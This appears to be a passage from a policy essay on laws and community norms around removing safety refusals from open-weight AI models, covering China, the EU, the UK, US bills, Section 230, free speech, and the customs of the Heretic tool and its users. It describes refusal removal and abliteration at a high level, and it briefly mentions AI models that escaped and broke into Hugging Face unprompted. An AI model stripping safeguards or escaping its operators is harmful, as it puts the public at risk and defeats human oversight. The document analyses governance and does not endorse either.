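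In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a document explaining how to test such a service. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also prepares questions that the model should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model with its refusals removed would almost certainly fail the first test, so a Chinese company couldn't lawfully build a public chatbot on one unless it added a filter or retrained the model to refuse.

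The measures don't cover organisations that develop AI but don't offer it to the Chinese public, so it's unclear how they apply to open-weight models. A company that publishes weights may not be providing a service, and someone who alters them at home for research clearly isn't. Chinese developers usually train their open models to follow the content rules anyway, partly because they run public services on the same models.

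Some of those refusals would be unwelcome outside China. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity presented the change as an improvement, and DeepSeek's licence allowed it. A Chinese company that offered the same model to the public would risk breaking the law. The United States and China would struggle to agree on a general ban on removing refusals, but they might agree to ban the removal of specific ones, such as refusals to help make biological weapons.

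China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, deals with open models more directly. It warns that a flaw in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for publishing an altered model. Stricter rules may follow, since the Jamestown Foundation reported in 2026 that Beijing was signalling a tiered approach to open-weight models. If China made its developers withhold the weights of their most capable models, people outside China too would have fewer capable models to modify.

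### Should the law target the model, its purpose or its use?

These laws intervene at different points, and each leaves some refusal-removed models alone.

| Target | Examples | What an authority has to show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties for models with systemic risk; EU ban on image systems without adequate safeguards | How capable the model is, or what it readily produces | Cheap changes by people who don't count as providers |
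| The stated purpose | UK offences for image generators; EU ban on systems intended for nudification | What someone made, adapted or offered it for | General models and vague descriptions |
| The use | UK offence of creating intimate images | What a person did with it | Private use that leaves no evidence |

A law that governs how people use a model interferes least with legitimate work. A novelist, a security tester and a fraudster can all have the same altered version of Larkspur, and only the fraudster breaks the law. Such a law is probably enough for a small model that adds little to what people could already do. But police usually act after someone has been harmed, and they may never find out which model the offender used.

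A law based on a tool's purpose lets police act earlier. It works well for tools with hardly any lawful use, such as a model trained to make abuse images. It works less well for hacking tools, because modifiers can avoid trouble by describing their models more blandly, as they can with hosts' rules.

Rules about the model itself, which fall mainly on the original developer, make most sense when a single misuse could be disastrous, because punishing someone after a biological attack would be too late. In the EU, the Commission could designate a model like GLM-5.3 as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. Z.ai would then have to assess what people could do with the model and reduce the risk, or face fines in the EU. That could influence how Z.ai releases its next model, but it would come too late for GLM-5.3.

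## What has the United States done, and what is it considering?

No federal law in the United States forbids removing an AI model's refusals or sharing the result. California requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish information about their risks, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, three competing bills would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. But these laws and bills focus on the companies that train such models, and largely leave out the people who modify them and the platforms that host the modified versions. A stricter rule would have to respect the constitutional right to free speech, and it could do little about models published abroad.

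### What states ask of large developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes largely the same requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such published plans as an emerging consensus, although the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate advanced AI.

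Publishing weights counts as releasing a model under SB 53, so it triggers these duties. But the law doesn't require a model to refuse anything. A developer could publish a dangerous model whose refusals can be removed in minutes, provided the developer told the truth and followed its own plan. If the developer promised in its plan to test a copy without refusals and then skipped the test, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

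Neither law covers people who modify a model unless they use a very large amount of computing power themselves. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards probably took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power set as California's threshold.

The law may not cover even the original GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open model, because training it may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 320 billion weights would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. It would need more if it used only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do.

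California nearly went much further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing a catastrophe. Derivatives included copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the original developer would have had to plan for refusal removal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after opponents argued that it would discourage companies from publishing weights.

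### What hosts must remove

The Take It Down Act is the main federal law on sexual deepfakes. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025 (Steptoe, *federal ai legislative tracker*, 2025). The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

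The Act covers pictures, not the models that make them. If someone uploaded a tool to Hugging Face for making fake nudes of a named politician, and advertised it there with one of those images, the Act would let her demand that the platform remove the image but not the tool. It is also debatable whether a site that mainly stores model files counts as a covered platform, since the definition's examples are messages, videos, images, games and audio.

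Anyone suing the host over the tool would probably face a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Congress had forum posts in mind, but a file of weights is arguably information too. If a fraudster used an altered Larkspur to rob a pensioner and she sued Hugging Face, the company could argue that her lawsuit treated it as the publisher of the modifier's file.

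Section 230 doesn't apply to federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so a host could still face prosecution for knowingly distributing child sexual abuse material, or a copyright claim from Meta. Nor does it cover content that the host helped to create. A company that only stores Larkspur has a good defence, but an access seller has a much weaker one, because its own servers produce the harmful answer. An image-editing Space on Hugging Face falls between the two. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated output.

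Section 230 covers users of online services as well as the companies that run them. A redistributor who re-uploads someone else's altered model might therefore claim the same protection, and could argue that compressing a file doesn't create its content any more than shrinking a photograph does. The person who altered the model couldn't claim that protection, at least for their own changes. Another part of the law protects services that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. Hugging Face therefore runs little risk of being sued for taking down altered models, and usually little risk for leaving them up.

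### From monitoring to talk of limits

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It judged the evidence too thin to justify restrictions but did not rule them out. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed signs of danger and keep the ability to act. At the time, open models trailed closed ones by more than they do now, and nobody had published an open model that could write working browser exploits.

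Attention shifted to altered models in April 2026, when members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of AI systems with their refusals removed. Over the next few months, the Trump administration began to intervene in releases of closed models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then received approval for a broad release in July. Such informal requests have no effect on weights that are already public.

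In July the administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and much of the discussion was about Chinese ones. Nvidia, which profits when people run open models, organised an open letter against such limits. In *ai safety*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) recounts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google added their names days later, after their absence drew attention.

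Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it did not support a ban, but Masnick, a critic of the company, argues that the restrictions it wanted would take away what makes open models good. A company can want conditions on the most dangerous releases without wanting to end open release. But Anthropic had published no open-weight models, so it would have lost less from such conditions than competitors that had.

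Senators also complained about the administration's handling of closed models. In August, they wrote in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office published, that unpredictable intervention gave customers more reason to choose open-weight models from China. They cited a suspension order that the Commerce Department had issued to Anthropic in June under a rarely used power. The senators objected to improvised rules rather than to oversight itself, and they also wanted the government to respond to OpenAI's escaped models, which had broken into Hugging Face in July.

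By September, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over another to restrain the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the second bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and allowed the government to block unsafe ones. The two aims are compatible if the restraints apply only to models that could do exceptional damage, unless the best American open model is one of them.

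Anthropic's proposal, which leaked in October, would have made blocking a model slower. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to independent evaluators. The delay matters for open models because an order to block one is nearly useless even a day after publication. Anthropic said it would revise some of the draft after safety advocates criticised it.

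### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for advanced AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first developed with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

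All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would stop states from passing stronger laws, unlike earlier proposals such as the Great American AI Act. That draft, from June, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

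| Bill | What happens before release | Does the original developer answer for altered versions? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers publish risk reports; independent organisations assess the largest companies | It may have to assess the risk of alteration, but the July version created no liability for it |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need federal approval | Depends on the conditions for approval |
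| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test models against federal safety standards | Possibly, through liability for models' unintended actions |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which would include publishing its weights. Suppose Larkspur's developer trains a successor with more than 10²⁶ operations, sells access to it and later publishes the weights. Publishing them would count as a "substantial modification" if it required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report, including the results of its assessments, by the time it released the weights.

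The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to a disaster, such as a weapon killing more than 50 people. A developer can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals, so it should arguably take this into account. The definition excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are AI models. This would partly solve the problem of small increases in risk adding up, because a developer couldn't excuse its model for supplying a nerve agent recipe by pointing to an open model that already does.

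The strictest checks, assessments by an independent organisation at least every six months, would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model after writing its own report. Size is a sensible measure of who can afford an audit, but it has little to do with what people could do with a published model.

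One clause requires developers to report any "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. If the licence forbids removing refusals, as Llama 4's probably does, each altered version could count as a reportable incident. Apache 2.0 authorises the modification, so there is nothing to report. The drafters were presumably thinking of intruders in a company's servers. California avoids the problem by requiring a report of such a modification only if someone dies or is injured.

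FRONTIER would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. An order could prevent the release of a model's weights only if the government acted before the developer uploaded them. The orders would bind developers, so one against Larkspur's developer would not by itself require Hugging Face to delete the copies.

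MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues compare to the administration's current informal practice. This suits open weights in one respect, because the government would decide before the weights are public, while its decision can still make a difference. Much would depend on what the approval covered. A regulator that had tested only the closed version would need to test the model again with its refusals removed before approving the weights. Hashim and colleagues mention no duties for those who modify or host models in MONITOR or either of the other bills.

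### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Critics say the draft would make it impossible to publish the weights of advanced models, though none of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans this outright.

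The critics could still be right about the effect, depending on what the standards require. If a standard limits what a model can do without its refusals, developers can publish any model that isn't dangerous once they are removed. If it requires refusals to survive hostile retraining, the *TamperBench* results suggest that no capable open model could meet it with current methods. If it covers only the version the developer releases, almost any open model could pass, and the test would reveal little about the modified copies people make later.

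The liability rule is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so the break-in was plainly unintended. But when a criminal asks an altered Larkspur for ransomware, the model does what its user intended and not what its developer intended. A court would also have to decide whether the altered model still belonged to the original developer under the rule. If it did, the developer would be responsible for everyone who might ever modify the file, a risk few companies could insure against. Congress could avoid this by making developers liable for failing to test for refusal removal, rather than for every later misuse.

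The sponsors have defended the bill without directly addressing open release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy says companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Beyer invites experts to comment on the text, which leaves room for a clause on open weights but doesn't answer the objection.

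Most of the Act would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If open models keep trailing closed ones by only a few months, developers could publish open models as capable as today's best closed ones long before the safety standards applied.

### Making modifiers responsible

Other proposals would cover people who modify models by changing who counts as a developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system as a developer, and it treats releasing an open-source system as deployment. Someone who removed a powerful model's refusals and published the result might therefore need to have it tested. They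 could argue that the modification was not substantial because it changed only a small part of the weights, and the government could reply that it removed the model's main safeguard.

A draft law by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is clearer. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially changes its weights becomes the developer of the new version. This seems fairer to Larkspur's original developer, which didn't remove the refusals. But it moves responsibility from an established company to a modifier who may have no office or bank account. It would work best against access sellers such as Abliteration.ai.

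It could also reduce the original developer's incentive to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because someone else would be responsible for what people did with it. A law could instead hold the developer responsible for publishing a model that was dangerous without its refusals, and the modifier responsible for removing them.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and courts have applied it to computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

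The government can regulate code even when the First Amendment protects it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it. The order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The government could defend a ban on publishing refusal-removed models in the same way.

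The free-speech claim for weights is weaker than Bernstein's, which concerned a program that a person wrote and other mathematicians could read. Nobody can read Larkspur's weights as a text, and they have no human author in that sense, which is also why the developer may have no copyright in them. A company would be in an awkward position if it told one court that its weights were too mechanical to regulate as speech and another that they were creative enough to own, or if it argued the reverse.

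A removal tool such as Heretic has a stronger claim because people wrote its code, although *Corley* also concerned a tool for getting around a safeguard. Research papers on how refusals work have the strongest claim. A law that punished people for explaining the subject would be much harder to defend than one that restricted the distribution of a finished model.

Whether a law would survive in court also depends on which refusals it covers. Courts are most suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint over another, so if Congress made it illegal to remove refusals about immigration or religion, the law would probably fail. A ban on distributing models that give working instructions for a biological weapon would have a much better chance, particularly if the government could show that the information was not already easy to find.

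### Models released abroad

The July version of FRONTIER covers foreign as well as domestic commerce, so it could apply to Z.ai. But an American fine would have little effect on a company that keeps its staff and money in China, and an order to withdraw GLM-5.3 would not remove it from ModelScope. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese companies as the world's default source of open weights. It calls for a safe harbour for open models, meaning legal protection for developers that meet set conditions. If those conditions included testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed, American companies would get legal protection for taking a precaution that now mostly costs them money.

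The government could try to keep Chinese models out instead. Masnick compares this idea to the campaign against TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because China might collect data on the app's American users. That reasoning applies to a chatbot that runs on servers in China, but not to a downloaded model, which can run on a computer with no internet connection. The president also can't use the main law on economic emergencies to block imports of information, and judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped an earlier attempt to ban TikTok.

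American law has much more power over the companies that bring foreign models to American users. Hugging Face, Ollama and Abliteration.ai are based in the United States, and Congress could require them to test, restrict access to, or stop offering the most dangerous models, wherever they come from. People could still download the files from a Chinese host, but they would lose the one-command installation and the ready-made service that make these models easy to use.

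## Can open-source communities set and keep their own norms?

People who alter models already have some customs. They put the change in the model's name, credit the original, publish a refusal rate and tell users to take responsibility for what they do. These customs mostly inform people, and few stop anyone from causing harm. A custom of leaving the most dangerous models alone would prevent more harm, but it would conflict with what some leading modifiers believe. The large redistributors might accept it more readily, especially if a host made it a condition of keeping their accounts.

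### What modifiers already do

People who remove Larkspur's refusals usually add "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic" to the model's name. This label reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Schools and companies that want the original can use it to avoid the modified version, and moderators and researchers can use it to find modified models. The label also attracts people who want help with a crime.

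Modifiers also name the original model, and Hugging Face has a field for this on the model's page. Some licences require a form of credit, but modifiers have their own reason to give it, because people search for altered versions of a particular model. Crediting the original doesn't restrain anyone either, but a host that wanted to restrict versions of GLM-5.3 would depend on these credits to find them.

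Many modifiers report how often the altered model still refuses. Stokel-Walker reports that the account offering an altered GLM-5.3 under conditions claims the model refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Such figures aren't comparable between models unless the testers used the same requests. A low rate is also a selling point, so this custom rewards whoever removes the most refusals. Outsiders would learn more from a test of what the model can do, but few modifiers could afford a serious one, and announcing that a model writes working ransomware would advertise it.

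Warnings mostly shift responsibility to the user. The person who modified the Dolphin models, which are in Ollama's registry, has compared an uncensored model to a knife or a car, whose owner is responsible for how they use it. Dolphin's pages also include advice to add safeguards before offering the model as a service. A careful builder who follows this advice could prevent some harm, but a fraudster will ignore it.

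Voluntary gating is the only one of these customs that hinders anyone, but modifiers don't seem to have a strong custom against re-uploading a gated model without the gate.

### The dispute of 2023

In an early argument on Hugging Face, a user defended the custom of sharing altered LLaMA models as "differential" weights, or deltas. A delta holds only the differences between the altered weights and the original ones, so it is useless without the original. In 2023 the user reported a refusal-removed model built on Meta's first LLaMA and alleged, in a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, that the modifier could not legally share it because the upload contained complete weights. Meta was then giving LLaMA only to approved researchers, and sharing a delta left that restriction in place, at least for people who didn't have the leaked copy.

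The modifier first replied that Meta could send takedown notices if it objected, and said they had meant to post a delta "out of respect, not legal obligation". After checking the file, they agreed that it was a full model, promised to replace it that day and thanked the person who had reported it.

Other users were less accommodating. One said the report was in bad faith, because nobody had complained about the dozens or even hundreds of other full LLaMA-based models on the site. This user thought the real objection was to removing refusals, and accused the complainant of emailing threats to the modifier. Others insulted the complainant. A Hugging Face employee closed the discussion because of the personal attacks and wrote that the company was "further investigating the original report". The company does not appear to have published the result.

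In another comment, a user pointed out that the model's page listed its licence as Apache 2.0, although LLaMA's own terms were much stricter. The modifier apologised and promised to correct the label.

The modifier accepted both complaints, which were easy to fix and concerned how to share someone else's work, not what the model would do for its users. When other participants suspected that the complainant was using a licensing rule to attack refusal removal, they defended the model and pointed out how many people broke the rule. A rule that most people ignore is hard to enforce against one person, especially if the group likes that person's work.

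The custom of sharing deltas also depended on Meta's policy. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under terms that let people share altered versions, so modifiers had little reason to share deltas after that. One participant in the dispute had argued that Meta had no plausible copyright claim because it had trained LLaMA on pirated books.

Later discussion among people who run models at home has often focused on quality. On r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for them, users argue about whether removing refusals makes a model less intelligent, and whose modified versions lose the least. Weidmann announced Heretic there in November 2025. According to its documentation, which also measures how much the model's other behaviour changed, one Gemma 3 model refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts before treatment and three afterwards. Modifiers can earn respect in such a forum by publishing a model that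 refuses little and still works well, but it is much harder to earn respect by deciding not to publish one.

### Heretic and its only maintainer

Weidmann supported removing refusals on principle. He objected to the power of a few large companies, called safety training "censorship", and told NPR that these companies' control over what is acceptable created "a stifling intellectual climate" in which he did not want to work.

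His tool, Heretic, helped standardise how other modifiers label their models. When someone uses it to upload a model, it can fill in the model's page with the name of the original, a statement that the model is "decensored" and a comparison of refusal counts. Modifiers who had never thought about labelling could therefore follow the custom by accepting the default. His choice of template probably did more for honest labelling than any written code of conduct would have, and it made the models easier for researchers to count.

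The Heretic Project also tried to make itself hard to shut down. In its post about infrastructure, it graded its dependence on other companies. Access to models and the community both got the worst grade, because nearly all the models were on Hugging Face and the community met on two American services, GitHub and the chat service Discord. Access to the code got a slightly better grade because of the Codeberg mirror, although that copy was read-only. The project has since opened a chat room on Matrix, a network that no single company runs, and a commenter noted that Software Heritage, an archive of source code, had saved both copies.

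Another commenter urged Weidmann to accept all pending contributions quickly, in case GitHub deleted the project and every copy of it on the site, as it had done with a LLaMA repository in 2023.

The post also gave Heretic a "bus factor" of one, meaning that the project would stall if one person disappeared, because only Weidmann could approve changes. He wanted more maintainers eventually, but worried about quality and security. The worry about security was reasonable, since in 2024 a contributor who had spent years winning the trust of the main maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, turned out to have hidden a back door in it.

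Heretic still had only one maintainer when its GitHub repository became a read-only archive on 28 November 2026. Weidmann, whose death the Hindustan Times reported on 1 December, had not yet built the larger organisation he had planned. Other contributors have continued the project. They did not need permission, because an open-source licence lets people copy the code, change it and publish their own version.

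The code was therefore less fragile than the bus factor suggested. Customs that depend on a maintainer are more fragile, because successors who take over the code have no obligation to run the project in the same way. They could add restrictions that Weidmann would have rejected, or remove the labels that his tool added by default. If several versions of Heretic appear, each can have its own rules, and users can choose the least demanding version.

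This also limits what a government or host can gain by persuading a maintainer to hold back. Suppose Weidmann had agreed to make Heretic reject GLM-5.3. Most users might have accepted the default while his version was the best, but anyone who understood the code could have deleted the check. An agreement with several maintainers, written into the project's rules and backed by the host, would be more likely to survive a change of leadership.

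### What researchers publish and what they hold back

Researchers who study refusal removal work under their own names and need employers and reviewers to trust them, so they have more reason to follow their field's customs. One custom is to discuss risks in an ethics statement. In their 2024 paper on refusal, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made it slightly easier to remove a model's safeguards. They argued that it did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals with further training. They also published their code.

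The argument was reasonable for skilled attackers, but it left out the possibility that someone would turn the research into a free tool for people with no skill, as Weidmann did about a year and a half later. An ethics statement usually covers what readers could do with a paper when it appears, but in this case the larger effect came from what other people built on it.

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, asks authors to describe their safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. They can answer that they have none if they justify it. This makes them think about the risk before they publish, but leaves most of the decision to them.

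Researchers can also restrict access to the riskiest part of their work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, helped create WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. The test questions are public, but researchers have to request access to an accompanying collection of biology papers. Reviewing requests works reasonably well for a small group of people who have a university or company to vouch for them. It would be harder to do for the thousands of people who download altered models.

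Others publish their findings but withhold the altered model. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did this in 2023 after cheaply removing the safeguards from a Llama 2 model. OpenAI did the same with the copies of gpt-oss that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible. Readers learned how weak the safeguards were without getting a ready-made model, but they could not check the results on the same weights.

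Withholding a release works only until someone else replicates it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two researchers at Brown University published their own replication before OpenAI released it. If the withheld release is a model with its refusals removed, someone else may replicate it within hours.

Researchers sometimes try to enforce their customs on outsiders. In 2022 hundreds of them signed a letter condemning the YouTuber who had deployed GPT-4chan. The letter made the research community's position clear, but it could not recall the copies of the model that people were already sharing by torrent. Such a letter might worry someone who hopes for a university post, but it has little effect on a pseudonymous modifier whose audience would enjoy the condemnation.

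### Why coordinated disclosure is only a partial model

Many computer security researchers and companies follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then describes the flaw publicly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, generally gives the maker 90 days. The delay lets the maker protect its users, and the deadline stops it from ignoring the problem. The finder gets public credit and sometimes money.

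Suppose a researcher discovers a new way to remove Larkspur's refusals and privately tells the developer. The developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. It could try to strengthen its next model, but no known defence reliably withstands hostile retraining, so 90 days would probably not be enough. The same method might work on models from a dozen other companies, and the researcher would have to decide which of those companies to trust with it.

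Publishing an altered model also differs from reporting a flaw, because a flaw becomes less useful to attackers once people install the fix, whereas an altered model goes on working. Defenders of Heretic might prefer to compare it with Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks that appeared in 2003. Critics said Metasploit armed criminals, but security teams now routinely use it to test their own systems. However, Metasploit also put pressure on software makers to fix flaws, and each fix made one of its attacks less useful, while developers of open-weight models can't respond to Heretic with similar fixes.

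The practice of giving advance warning does carry over to people who modify models. They could follow Z.ai's staged release and agree to wait a few weeks before publishing altered versions of an exceptionally capable new model. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, said in November that frontier capability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent", according to Stokel-Walker. That may be overstated, since his company sells protection against attacks and the best open models still trail closed ones by some months. But even a short delay would help defenders if they used it to update their software.

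Modifiers who delayed a release would lose some of the attention and downloads that the first altered version of a popular model attracts. A delay would also do little to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3, because its original safeguards are so easy to get past that attackers don't need to wait for an altered copy.

### Commitments that might hold

Modifiers would probably find it easiest to rule out models for making child sexual abuse material. Hosts and even Abliteration.ai already prohibit this use, and few people who object to refusals about politics or fiction would defend it in public. Researchers have found that refusals in different categories correspond to distinct internal patterns, so a modifier might be able to keep this refusal while removing others, though this would need testing.

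A commitment to leave out models above a danger threshold would be more contentious. Weidmann's argument about power applies most strongly to the best models, which the threshold would exclude, so someone who shares his view would see the commitment as giving in to the companies. Many other modifiers have no such cause, but most have published only one model, so they may never hear of the commitment or care what other modifiers think of them.

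The few large redistributors are better candidates, particularly those that convert models of every kind and could promise not to convert any model on a shared list. Outsiders could easily check whether a converter had kept its promise, because its models and many of the requests it receives are public.

Converters might break their promise the first time many users asked them to, so Hugging Face would probably have to make keeping it a condition of keeping the account. The company could also reward compliance, for example with faster uploads or a mark on the account's page. Security researchers keep to disclosure deadlines partly because they get credit for it, and converters might respond to similar incentives. Heretic's new maintainers could also make their tool check the same list. Users could remove the check from their own copies, but many would leave it alone.

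Modifiers who distrust AI companies would be unlikely to accept such a list from Anthropic or Google. A better list would rely on published tests by bodies such as AISI, explain why each model was included and let people challenge entries. Each entry could also expire after a few months unless new tests justified keeping it. This deadline, borrowed from coordinated disclosure, would partly answer Weidmann's objection, because the public would lose access for a limited time rather than permanently. If entries never expired, converters would have to turn away more and more of the models their users ask for, which would give them good reason to abandon the list.
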